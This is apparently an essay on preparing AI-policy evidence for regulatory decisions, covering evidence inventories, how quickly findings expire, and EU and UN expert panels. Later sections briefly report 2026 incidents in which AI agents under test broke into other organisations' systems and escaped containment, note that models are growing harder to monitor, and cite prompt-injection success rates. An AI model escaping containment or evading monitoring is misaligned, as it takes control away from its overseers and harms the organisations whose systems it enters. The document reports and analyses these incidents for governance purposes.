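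Evaluators and companies can also settle access agreements, including terms on confidentiality, security and the right to publish, before there is a model to test. Charnock and colleagues suggest that common standards would shorten these negotiations, and that each company should appoint one person to coordinate with evaluators. The UK's AI Security Institute has made some preparations of this kind, including an agreement with its US counterpart under which the two began to organise joint testing, and an evaluation framework that anyone can use.

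Researchers can also commit to an analysis before they see the results, which is called pre-registration. This makes it harder to suspect them of choosing the method that gave the answer they wanted. Hong and colleagues registered their trial before it began, then registered a detailed statistical plan and wrote the analysis code before they learned which participants had used AI. So few people completed the tasks that the original statistical test was no longer suitable, and the team replaced it before learning which group had done better. Having the code ready should shorten the analysis, although the paper still took almost six months to appear.

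It also helps to ask officials in advance what result would matter to them. In *Preparing better*, Adam, Buchman and colleagues (2024) review an American partnership that formed in April 2020 and ended up running 11 trial protocols for COVID-19 treatments. They think three would be enough next time, and they advise researchers to agree with regulators on what to measure before an emergency or in its first weeks. For an AI trial, a ministry might say that it would act if AI doubled novices' success rate but not if it raised the rate by a tenth. The team could then recruit enough people to distinguish between those two effects.

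Keeping a study ready takes money and patience. Brittain, Meakin and colleagues set up a flu trial at 40 sites and put it into "hibernation", aiming to enrol the first patient within four weeks of activation (*Conducting a randomised trial during an influenza pandemic*, 2015). Every year they had to check that the sites were still interested, review the contracts and replace drugs that were about to expire. Blandford and colleagues found hospitals reluctant to set up a study that might lie dormant indefinitely. Some management systems also flagged the dormant studies as having failed to recruit anyone.

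The effort could be worthwhile for the team in the example above. If it already had its approvals and could enrol participants within four weeks, as the flu trial aimed to, it could begin as late as 28 January 2027. It would then have time for the full trial even if it heard of the decision in December 2026.

### Choosing a study when the date might move

All of this planning assumes that the date will hold, and many regulatory dates don't. A simple formula can help a team compare a study that depends on one date with a study that would be useful at any time. It is only an illustration, and the numbers below are invented:

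Expected value = q·u·[(1 − s) + s·exp(−λk)]·V + R − C

- q is the chance that the study is ready by the decision date.
- u is the chance that officials use it if it is ready.
- s is the chance that the date slips, and k is the length of the delay in months.
- λ is the share of its relevance that the study loses each month, for instance because newer models replace those it tested.
- V is the value of the study if officials use it.
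- R is its value whatever happens to the date, for example to other researchers.
- C is its cost.

V, R and C are in the same arbitrary units. The part in square brackets equals 1 if the date is certain to hold and shrinks as a delay becomes more likely or the study ages faster.

In this example, V = 100, C = 8 and k = 16, the number of months by which legislators postponed the AI Act's rules for listed high-risk uses. Study A answers a question about one particular rule. Study B develops a general method for measuring a risk. Study B is harder to finish on time and officials are less likely to use it directly, but it goes out of date slowly and other researchers can build on it.

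| Study | q | u | λ | R | Value if s = 0.1 | Value if s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, for one rule | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 1 | 8.1 | 2.0 |
| B, general method | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 9 | 5.9 | 5.4 |

For Study A, q·u·V is 0.8 × 0.2 × 100 = 16. After a 16-month delay, it would keep exp(−0.8), or about 45%, of its relevance. With a 10% chance of delay, the bracketed term is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.45, or about 0.945, so the first part of the formula is 15.1. Adding R and subtracting C gives 8.1. With an 80% chance of delay, the bracketed term falls to 0.56 and the total to about 2.0. Study B starts with only 5 points from official use, but it would keep 85% of its relevance after the same delay, so its total hardly changes.

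Study A is the better choice if the chance of a delay is below about 37%, and study B is better if it is higher. Teams will often be close to that threshold, since a chance of around one in three is ordinary for a complicated law.

The comparison also depends heavily on guesses. Most of Study B's advantage comes from the 9 points for its value to other researchers, which nobody can measure in advance. If that figure were 5, Study A would come out ahead even with an 80% chance of delay. The chance of use, u, is almost as uncertain. A team should try several values for each number and be wary of any choice that a small change in one of them would alter. Scoring studies this way may also favour questions whose answers are easy to measure.

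The formula leaves out the possibility that the government cancels the decision altogether. Multiplying the first part by the chance that the decision happens at all accounts for this. If there were a 30% chance of cancellation and a 10% chance of delay otherwise, Study A would fall to 3.6 and Study B to 4.4, so B would score higher even though a delay was unlikely. The formula also keeps q fixed, although a postponement gives a late study more time to finish. In this example, that would help B more than A, because B is less likely to be ready for the original date.

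A harder problem is the assumption behind V that any use of the study is good. A group that wants strict rules might run a trial and find no significant effect, as Hong and colleagues did, and opponents of the rules could then cite it. If the finding is right, that benefits the public, even if it is unwelcome to the group that paid for the trial. But officials could also mistake an inconclusive result for proof of safety, which would make V negative. Hong and colleagues warn against using their trial to estimate the worst that the most advanced AI could do, and a team would be wise to agree on a similar warning before it knows which side the result will help.

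## Evidence inventories and how they are kept current

An evidence inventory is a maintained record of research findings, sorted by the policy question they bear on. It lists the strength and date of each finding and the gaps that remain. When an official asks a question that a research team has already studied, the inventory helps the team quickly find the study, recall its weaknesses and judge whether the result holds for current AI models.

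### What goes into a record

Each record starts with a policy question worded as an official would ask it. For example, a committee might vote on "Should developers have to show that their safeguards withstand attack before release?", whereas "How robust is refusal training?" is a research topic. A finding can be listed under several questions, which helps when one date slips and another bill arrives first.

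The inventory next records the claim and the conditions under which it is true. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote in the first Key Update, a short supplement to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, that AI systems could complete some coding tasks that take people over two hours. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues gave a figure of about half an hour in the next full edition. The second figure is lower because it is for tasks that the systems complete reliably, while the first is for tasks they complete half the time. An inventory that left out the success rate would make the two findings look contradictory.

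The study field gives the source and the kind of evidence. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts the evidence for safety cases into seven categories: empirical, comparative, risk-based, expert-derived, formal, operational and mechanistic. Empirical evidence includes test results, while operational evidence comes from systems in use. The label helps because an official who wants to know how often something goes wrong in practice can't use an expert panel's estimate.

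The record should also name the model and the test date, which can be much earlier than the publication date. The 2025 biology trial was published six months after the test.

The strength of evidence is harder to record. Medicine has a widely used scale, GRADE, which runs from high to very low certainty, but AI safety has no agreed equivalent, so a team has to choose its own grades and write down the reason for each. Beside the grade, the team lists known objections. These include flaws in the study's design and the terms of the work, such as whether the developer paid the evaluators, how long they had with the model, and whether they were free to publish unfavorable results. Opponents will raise these points, so it is better to have checked them first.

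The last three fields are an expiry date, a contact who can answer follow-up questions, and the gap, meaning what the finding leaves open and what kind of study would settle it.

### One complete record

The lag between open-weight and closed models is a good example because several groups have measured it and got different answers. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and its developer can't control what people do with it. A law that requires companies to put safeguards on their own services will therefore protect the public less once people can download an equally capable model.

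The second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, November 2025) put the lag of open-weight models at less than a year and noted that it had shortened. By July 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) gave a range of 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. The research group Epoch AI (2026) estimated six to seven months for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated a lag of about three months on 3 December for the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

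| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy question | If the law requires safeguards on closed models, how soon will people be able to download a model with similar abilities? |
| Claim | In 2026, the best open-weight models were 3 to 12 months behind the best publicly available closed models on common benchmarks, depending on the capability |
| Study | Casper and Mindermann, a synthesis by more than 100 contributors; later estimates by Epoch AI (cybersecurity) and Raschka (general benchmarks). Empirical and comparative |
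| Model and date tested | Various models up to July 2026; Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026 |
| Strength | Moderate. Several estimates agree on a year or less, but all rely on benchmark scores |
| Known objections | Developers may train models to do well on benchmarks. An average can hide a longer or shorter lag for one dangerous ability. Companies have stronger models that they have not released |
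| Expiry date | 3 March 2027, or earlier if a new open-weight model comes close to the best closed one |
| Contact person | The team member who checks the figure each quarter; Stephen Casper, a lead writer of the synthesis, for questions about its range |
| Gap | The lag for help with biological weapons, after someone has deliberately retrained the open-weight model for that purpose |

The expiry date is three months after the latest estimate. If open-weight models lag closed models by about three months, they could by then match the closed models in Raschka's comparison, and closed models will probably have improved too.

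The gap field matters here because an official might read the record as meaning that a rule for closed models gives the public at least three months of extra time, which the evidence doesn't support for any particular danger. Casper and Mindermann list testing what open-weight models can do after malicious retraining as a research priority, so a team looking for its next study could start with this gap.

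### Conservation Evidence, gap maps and living reviews

The closest model for such an inventory is the Conservation Evidence database, based at the University of Cambridge. Its researchers list the actions people might take to conserve a group of animals or a type of habitat. They then search the literature for studies that tested each action and summarise every study in a paragraph of plain English. A panel of experts scores the actions for effectiveness, certainty of the evidence and harm. If the researchers find no studies of an action, it stays on the list with a note saying so.

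A team building an AI inventory could work in the same order, first listing the measures a legislator might realistically choose, such as testing before release, incident reports or age limits on companion apps, and then looking for studies of each. A team that starts from its own publications will tend to overestimate how well they answer the important questions.

Compilations of this kind have sometimes been timely. Rose and colleagues describe a Swedish case in which supporters of a new way of managing wetlands published a compilation of knowledge, which let them use a policy window. In Britain, officials had already decided to help pollinators when they looked for research to put into their strategy. Neither example shows what would have happened without prepared evidence.

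An evidence gap map shows where studies exist. It is usually a grid with measures down one side and outcomes along the other. Each cell shows how many studies link the two, so an empty cell marks a gap. Maps don't normally report what the studies found, so a team can make one faster than a full review. *Rapid Exploratory Maps and their potential role in supporting evidence-to-policy dialogues* (2026) argues for using them early because policymakers and researchers rarely know at the outset exactly what a review should cover. It also argues that a review begun without knowing how much evidence exists can disappoint the people who asked for it, who may then trust research less. The paper is based mainly on its authors' experience of making maps, including some early versions made with AI, so it is closer to practical advice than to a test of the method.

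Reviewers keep a living review current by adding new studies after publication and correcting the results when someone retracts a paper or supplies better data. The method began in medicine, and researchers have started to use it for AI. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), for example, pools the results of many studies in a living meta-analysis of how generative AI affects mathematics learning. The paper acknowledges that including studies quickly involves a trade-off with traditional practice, and that a living format doesn't guarantee a valid result.

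Of the three, the living review is probably the most important for AI and the hardest to fund. A study of whether hedgerows help bees can stay useful for decades, but a database of AI findings that nobody has updated for a year may be worse than none, because officials could assume it is current.

### The International AI Safety Report's cycle

The *International AI Safety Report* is the largest attempt to keep the evidence on AI risks current. Its first edition came out in January 2025, and planning for the second ran from February to July of that year. More than 30 people wrote the second edition, and the secretariat had 14 staff, nine at the UK AI Security Institute and five at Mila. Outside specialists reviewed early drafts. The advisory panel, senior researchers, and reviewers from companies and civil society then commented on a consolidated draft. The finished report has 220 pages and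 1,451 references, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) dates the report's release to 3 February, shortly before the India summit. The report took a year from the start of planning to publication, about as long as the interval between editions.

Annual publication is slow for this subject. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) explains why the team added Key Updates. When the first edition appeared, models trained to reason step by step were new and nobody was sure what they would lead to. By October, millions of people used them daily. Over the same months, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to about 25%.

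Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources dates the updates to 15 October and 25 November 2025 in *First key update* (2025) and *Second key update* (2025). Each covered part of the full report's subject, with capabilities and their implications for risk in October and safeguards and risk management in November. The updates also had fewer writers than the full report, 18 for the first and 13 for the second.

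The team also narrowed the second edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. This made the report easier to keep current, but officials working on those subjects now need other sources.

More than eight months passed between the first edition and the October supplement. The report is also organised by risk rather than by policy question, so an official deciding whether to require outside testing would have to gather relevant material from several chapters. A small team could help just by re-sorting the report's findings under the questions in its own regulatory calendar.

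### The UN panel, the Singapore Consensus and public databases

The United Nations set up a similar body on a much tighter schedule. In February 2026, the General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), and they first met on 3 March, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July, 120 days after first meeting and five days before governments met in Geneva for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Any delegation that settled its position in June would not have had the report.

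The panel covers a broader subject than the *International AI Safety Report*. It considers health, education, jobs, languages and the environment as well as security, but not military uses. The most useful part for an inventory is a list of questions the panel can't yet answer confidently, including whether the rules work. The panel counted over 40 types of governance instrument and found that they rarely measure real-world effectiveness. A legislator who wants to know which kind of rule reduces harm will therefore find little evidence, though there is plenty about the risks themselves.

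The panel may also publish short briefs between its annual reports, and it has named child safety as one possible subject. Its next annual report should inform the Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, so researchers can plan for that date.

The Singapore Consensus is an inventory of research still to do. Casper and Mindermann wrote it with other coordinators after a conference in May 2026, and its contributors came from 13 countries. A section for policymakers sorts the priorities by policy area, such as cyber misuse, child safety, mental health and open-weight models. Each entry describes what is at stake, identifies the most urgent research and shows where to find details.

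This arrangement helps separate missing knowledge from knowledge that isn't being used. On child safety and sexual images, for example, the contributors consider the science comparatively mature. They want developers to adopt existing detection tools and common standards, and to build safeguards that others can't easily remove. A think tank that proposed another detection tool might be adding to the part of the work that needs it least. On mental health, the contributors call for real-world trials and cautious, gradual release of products, as in medicine. The document doesn't list upcoming decisions or their dates, so a team would have to match its priorities to a calendar.

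Public databases cover harms that have already happened. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) both maintain collections of AI incidents, and MIT also has a repository of AI risks drawn from published lists. These sources are useful for finding cases and checking that a list of risks is complete, but they are poor sources for rates. The OECD's monitor relies on news reports, so a rise in its count could reflect more harm, more news coverage of AI, or both. An inventory entry based on it should be used only as evidence that a kind of incident happens, not of how often.

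### How quickly findings expire

The shelf life of a finding, meaning how long it stays accurate enough to use, can be very short for AI. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test set in unfamiliar interactive environments. When *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced the test in March, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up, according to results quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026). With a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, it scored 100%. A spring briefing that described such problems as beyond AI would have been badly wrong by autumn.

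A finding can also go out of date because the test behind it stops being a good measure, even if the published score hasn't changed. SWE-bench Verified measures whether AI can fix real software problems. The best systems solved almost none of its problems at the start of 2024, about 40% late that year and over 60% by mid-2025. In the first Key Update, Bengio and colleagues warned that some of this improvement might come from memorization. One analysis had found that models' output overlapped word for word with the benchmark's problems by up to 35%, compared with 18% for similar tasks from other benchmarks. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, as Epoch AI (2026) reports in *SWE-bench Verified*. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, so the published scores had become poor evidence of skill.

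Records sometimes disagree. The UN panel gives the best score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, as 19% in January 2025, while Bengio, Clare and Prunkl give about 10% for the beginning of that year. The difference may come from the version of the test or how it was run. The discrepancy hardly affects the trend, since the score had reached 88% by 2026, but an inventory should keep both figures with their sources until someone finds out why they differ.

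A rough calculation can turn the pace of progress into an expiry date. Suppose a team has found that AI can't yet complete some worrying task. Let M be the margin, meaning the time the task would take a person divided by the length of the longest tasks that AI can complete. Let D be the time in which that length doubles. Then:

Shelf life = D × log₂(M)

The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that AI could complete doubled every four to seven months. In August 2025, the best systems could complete tasks that take a person about two hours, with 50% reliability. If the task of concern takes a person 16 hours, it is eight times as long, or three doublings away. That would take 12 months at the fast rate and 21 at the slow one. A cautious team would use the fast rate and let the finding expire in August 2026.

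If M is only 2, the shelf life at the fast rate is four months. Three months of evaluation and six weeks of briefing take longer than that, so the finding could be out of date before anyone uses it. The team would do better to tell officials that AI is likely to manage the task soon.

The formula assumes steady progress on tasks that people can measure in hours, but ARC-AGI-3 shows that scores can move faster than that, so an upper limit is sensible. The limits below are judgements, and a team should shorten them if its findings keep failing their checks.

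| Kind of finding | Longest time before retesting | Retest sooner if |
|---|---|---|
| AI can't do something | The calculated shelf life or six months, whichever is shorter | A new model sets a record on a related test |
| AI can do something | One year | Officials need to know how well or how cheaply |
| A safeguard resists attack | Three months | The developer changes the model, or someone publishes a new attack |
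| AI affects its users in some way | One year | People start to use the product differently |
| A count of incidents or company policies | Three months | A new reporting rule takes effect |

Evidence about safeguards gets a short time limit because attackers keep finding ways around them, so a test passed in June may be a poor guide to how a safeguard will handle attacks in September. Developers' own figures show that prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in what a model reads, has become slightly less successful over time. But in the second Key Update, Bengio and colleagues found that attackers with ten attempts still succeeded about half the time.

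The team should also retest anything it plans to use for a particular decision, even if the record hasn't expired. If briefing for a vote on 1 December 2027 begins on 20 October, a three-month evaluation would have to start by 20 July.

Evidence that AI can do something dangerous stays valid longer than evidence that it can't, because later models rarely lose an ability. If a team deletes expired records, the reassuring ones will disappear first, and the inventory will look more alarming than the research it came from. Teams should keep expired records visible and clearly labeled, and should budget for retesting reassuring findings as well as alarming ones.

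### Gaps that only disclosure rules can fill

Some gaps will remain however early a team starts, because companies hold the information. Outsiders can test a released model, but many developers' terms of service discourage the attempts to break safeguards that such tests require. Legal protection for good-faith research would solve that problem, but outsiders would still lack the results of tests inside the company, figures on how people use its products, and a record of failures that never reached the news.

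The UN panel found that the law requires some disclosures, but government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 developers on how much they published, found them least open about the effects of their models after release. Some companies publish valuable summaries of how people use their models, but each company picks the categories and can stop publishing them at any time, so nobody can rely on having next year's figures before a vote.

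A disclosure rule can set the definitions and the timetable. For incidents, it has to specify who must report, what counts as an incident and who receives the report. For tests, it could require companies to publish the conditions along with the score, including how much time and access outside evaluators had. Without these details, a researcher can't fill in the inventory's strength and objections fields for a company's own findings.

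The AI Act mostly requires companies to share safety information with authorities rather than publish it. This helps the AI Office, but a university or charity can't put a confidential file in its inventory. That matters because journalists and academics have often uncovered harm. There are good reasons to keep some results private, such as the details of a test on biological weapons, but the authority could still publish when the test took place, on which model, and whether the result led the company to add safeguards.

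Disclosure burdens companies, especially small developers, so a request for it should be specific. When a consultation opens, the gap field of an inventory is a good place to find a specific request. For the open-weight record, a useful one would be for the date when each company's best internal model first reached a given score. Outsiders can compare the release dates of open and closed models, but they can't tell how long a company had a closed model before releasing it.

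## Standing capacity to answer within days or weeks

An evidence inventory doesn't help much in an emergency if everyone who understands it is busy. Some questions also come up at times that no regulatory calendar could have predicted. In the summer of 2026, for example, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing got into other organisations' computer systems, and European officials had to work out what to ask the two companies.

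A team with rapid-response capacity keeps people, methods and agreements ready so that it can answer questions in days or weeks. Much of the delay this avoids is administrative. A good researcher can read the ten most relevant papers in two days, but may need a month to get access to a model, sign a confidentiality agreement and find out which official wants the answer.

### What has to exist before the question

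Suppose a ministry plans to give its staff an AI agent that reads their email. The minister has to decide in two weeks and wants to know how easily an attacker could take control of the agent by hiding instructions in a message. A think tank has studied this, but its inventory record is five months old, past the three-month limit suggested earlier for evidence about safeguards. The table shows one way to use the ten working days, with illustrative timings.

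| Working day | Work | What must already exist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agree on the question with the official and learn what choice depends on it | A named official and a named lead researcher |
| 1 | Pick the people who will answer, leaving out anyone with a stake in the result | Current declarations of interest |
| 2–5 | Search the inventory and recent studies; rerun old tests on the current model | A written review method, model access and permission to publish |
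| 6–7 | Draft two pages; a second person checks the figures and the rejected studies | A template and a second person with time to spare |
| 8 | An outside specialist reads the draft | A signed confidentiality agreement |
| 9 | One person approves the answer or sends it back | A sign-off rule and a deputy |
| 10 | Send the answer and talk it through with the official | The same official, or a colleague who knows about the request |

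The right-hand column lists the standing capacity. A team that lacks any of it has to create it during the ten days, and some of it takes longer than that. For example, a company's lawyers are unlikely to agree to new terms for testing a model that quickly.

The rule for who signs off on a statement is easy to neglect. If a whole board must approve every statement, one absent member can delay the answer, but without any approval step, a tired researcher's mistake may reach a minister. The simplest rule is to have one person decide by a deadline and let colleagues attach a short dissent.

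Declarations of interest are awkward in AI because the people who know a model best have often worked for its developer or been paid to test its models. A team can choose someone else to lead or disclose the connection to the official, but only if it knows about the connection before the work begins.

### Rapid reviews in health policy

Health ministries have used rapid-review services for years. The McMaster Health Forum in Canada, for instance, has let policymakers choose deadlines from three to 90 business days. Longer deadlines let reviewers cover more kinds of evidence. A full systematic review often takes more than a year.

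Rapid reviewers save time by narrowing the question, searching fewer databases and giving one person work that two would normally do. To limit the harm from using one person, Cochrane, an international network that produces health reviews, recommends that two people first screen at least a fifth of the abstracts to check that they agree. One of them can then screen the rest, but a second person should recheck every abstract the first rejected.

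*Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* (Gartlehner et al., 2020) reports an online experiment in which people screening alone missed 13% of the relevant studies, while pairs missed 3%. Missing 13% may not change a conclusion that rests on 60 studies, but an AI question might have only five relevant studies, and missing the one that tested current models could reverse the answer. A small literature is also quick to screen, so an AI team can often have two people read all of it.

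Health reviewers have an advantage over AI teams because a drug stays the same after its trial. Findings about AI go out of date so quickly that an AI team needs to be able to run tests as well as read about them.

### How the Scientific Panel works

Article 68 of the AI Act provides for the Scientific Panel that advises the AI Office, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) contains the panel's working rules.

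The Commission took almost 15 months to appoint the panel after adopting the rules for it on 7 March 2025. It opened the call for experts on 16 June, with a deadline of 14 September. Applicants needed a PhD or equivalent experience and had to be independent of AI providers, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025). That October, Zenner (2025), in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, ranked the panel among Europe's most influential bodies for digital governance, although it had no members yet. The Commission appointed 60 members on 1 June 2026, as it announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The duties for general-purpose models had by then applied for ten months, but the panel was in place two months before the Commission could enforce them, which was the most important date for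 its work.

Members serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew, and most work at universities. According to the European Commission, each member signed declarations of confidentiality and commitment before starting work. Their declarations of interest are public. The AI Office and the Commission's research service provide the secretariat, and qualified applicants who were not selected go on a reserve list. The panel therefore has most of the items in the right-hand column of the table, including a known recipient, the AI Office.

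Its strongest tool is the qualified alert, a formal warning about a general-purpose model. The implementing regulation and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) describe the steps:

1. Members decide to prepare an alert, which they can do at any time without being asked. They need reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model meets them if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.
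2. They write down the facts and their reasons, with contact details for the model's provider.
3. A simple majority of the members votes for the alert. With all 60 seats filled, that takes 31 votes.
4. The panel sends the alert through a secure interface. The AI Office has two weeks to deal with it, but if it asks for more information, the alert doesn't count as complete until the panel has supplied it.
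5. The Office either closes the alert or takes action, such as demanding documents or evaluating the model. It has to inform the AI Board, on which the member states sit, before it acts. A rapporteur (the member who leads a task) and two other panel members then advise the Commission.

The panel has no automatic access to models or company files. A rapporteur can ask the Commission to demand documents from a provider if at least 20 members, a third of the panel, agree. The AI Office has two weeks to consider this request too, and can refuse it. Only the rapporteur and two contributors may read what the company sends, and only for a limited time. If an alert depended on those documents, at least 28 of the 31 people voting for it would not have seen them.

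An alert that needs company documents would therefore take up to four weeks of official processing, plus the time for the company to reply and for the panel to write and vote. Two months seems a realistic total. That may be fast enough for a risk that grows with each new model, but it is far too slow for an agent already running out of control in someone's network. In that case the AI Office would have to act without an alert, which it can do.

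The pay rules are another weakness. The Commission pays rapporteurs and contributors for tasks the AI Office requests, but members who prepare an alert on their own initiative receive only expenses. The panel's most independent power therefore depends on busy academics volunteering their time.

### What the October 2026 meeting produced

The panel's first urgent question came four months after its appointment. By 7 September, the Commission was examining one incident and had received a report on it from OpenAI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). On 9 October, the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, the difficulty of monitoring new models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones.

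*AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told the panel in her opening remarks that the AI Office had sent its first formal requests for information. The requests, which the panel's discussion came too late to shape, went to providers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models.

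The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* credits the panel with contributing questions to the Office's next requests, which went to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed as a result. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes a similar request for additional information, which also covered reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, a subject on the October agenda.

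The panel's questions reached the companies in less than seven weeks. This result is modest but useful, because a regulator can use a good question to obtain facts that outside researchers can't get. How much the panel added is hard to judge, because the AI Office might have thought of the same questions itself. The Commission's account mentions no qualified alert and no published opinion.

The panel met again on 23 November, in person for the first time. Almost six months after the appointments, it was still discussing the scope of its initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The Commission had recruited the panel's members in time for its new powers, but they did not yet have prepared methods to use.

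Quick advice also has limited value if the regulator's authority is in doubt. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) discusses whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing, and the lawyers in Constantin's account think its research exemption may exclude them. Herbosch (2026), a panel member, argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that companies had to report the best-known of the summer's incidents but might not have to report future ones.

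The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was faster than the EU panel. Its first short brief was about the incident involving OpenAI. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the brief on 21 September, 18 days before the EU panel's special meeting. The UN panel released an unedited version so that it would be ready for world leaders gathering in New York. The brief separated what the incident showed from what more capable agents might do later, which is good practice for any rapid answer. The UN panel also had an easier job than the EU panel, because it was writing for the public and had no legal procedure to follow.

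Four days later, the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest on the panel. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) had reported links to people who had funded OpenAI and Anthropic. Such links don't make the brief wrong, but readers learned of them only after reading the findings, which made the problem look worse. The EU's rules might not have kept people with similar links off its own panel. They bar employment or contracts with an AI provider that could affect a member's independence, but mainly require disclosure of other interests. Disclosing the links in advance would at least have made the story somewhat less damaging.

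### Technical staff in Brussels, London and Washington

An expert panel can suggest what to test, but running the tests takes staff. The AI Office has the strongest legal powers, but only one of its six units works on AI safety, and it buys in some of the skills it lacks. In 2025, the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance, divided among risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Once signed, such a contract can give the Office specialists within days, as long as the question falls under its terms.

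Critics doubt this is enough. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports complaints in Europe about the pace and resourcing of enforcement. In November, The Future Society and two other civil society groups wrote to EU leaders that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those declarations, including companies' evaluation results and the computing power they use.

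The UK AI Security Institute has less legal power but more practice at testing. It had over 100 technical staff by 2025. Its three-day test of Claude Opus 4.6 would hardly have been possible without existing tests and a working relationship with Anthropic. However, access to models is voluntary, so a company that objects to the institute's questions can stop cooperating.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. It also depends on voluntary agreements and had a much smaller staff in 2025. That September it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, about six weeks after the newest one came out. Anyone could download the models, so the center didn't need DeepSeek's permission. The same approach would not work for a closed model whose developer refused access.

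The British institute looks best prepared to answer quickly, while the AI Office is better placed when a company is unwilling to help. Each could make up for the other's weakness if the AI Office used the institute's tests, and Virkkunen has called for closer cooperation between national AI safety bodies. They would need to agree on terms beforehand, since a company may have given the institute information on condition that it not be passed on.

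*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London think tank Chatham House (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), proposes that governments give safety institutes a formal role in responding to crises, in addition to advising and monitoring. Governments would fund this role and define in advance the conditions that trigger emergency decisions, subject to democratic control. The institutes would also need technical means of intervening, such as agreed procedures for shutting down a model. Wilkinson and colleagues base the proposal on finance, cybersecurity and public health, where they found that crisis responses worked best when they could use existing institutions and expertise.

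A formal mandate would help in the first hours of a crisis, when officials may otherwise argue over who is in charge. But it could also reduce the institutes' access to unreleased models, since companies may be less willing to share them with testers who can order them switched off. Wilkinson and colleagues want companies to share more information with governments, but governments would probably need a law to get it from reluctant companies.

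They also warn that disputes over the experts' authority made cooperation harder during COVID-19. People will have trouble believing an institute if they first hear of it on the day it orders a shutdown. It would do well to publish ordinary findings for several years beforehand, including some that the government dislikes.

### Exercises and runbooks

Officials can find out what they lack by rehearsing a crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three rehearsals that RAND Europe developed with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, to carry out large numbers of cyberattacks. In the second round,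 a rival released an open-weight model with the same abilities and few safeguards, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer no longer solved the problem.

The players spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis, because nobody had agreed on a threshold. They had no baseline assessment of which public systems were most exposed to AI-enabled attacks, so they could not decide what to protect first. They had to rely on the developer's own account of how dangerous FlowGPT was. International negotiations moved too slowly to help. The players found practical instructions for the most exposed organisations more useful than broad public warnings.

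A research group could prepare something for each of these gaps. For example, it could draft a threshold for officials to debate when there is no crisis, or list the tests that would show whether a developer's assurances about a model are justified. The exercises are weaker evidence of what would happen in a real crisis. The organisers chose the scenario, and a story about a model that the government can't evaluate will lead players to ask for more evaluators. The UK institute, which helped design the exercises, itself evaluates models. Still, the confusion over thresholds is hard to dismiss, because it arose among the kind of people who would have to decide.

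Think tanks can rehearse too, but few have written down what they would do. A memo for an event in early 2026 recommends that every AI organisation keep a runbook, a detailed list of tasks for an emergency, and update it twice a year. The runbook should cover the one to three crises the organisation thinks most likely to make AI the leading issue in American politics. When the memo's author asked people who expected drastic change within two or three years what they would do in such a crisis, they had no specific plan beyond flying to Washington and talking to everyone they knew.

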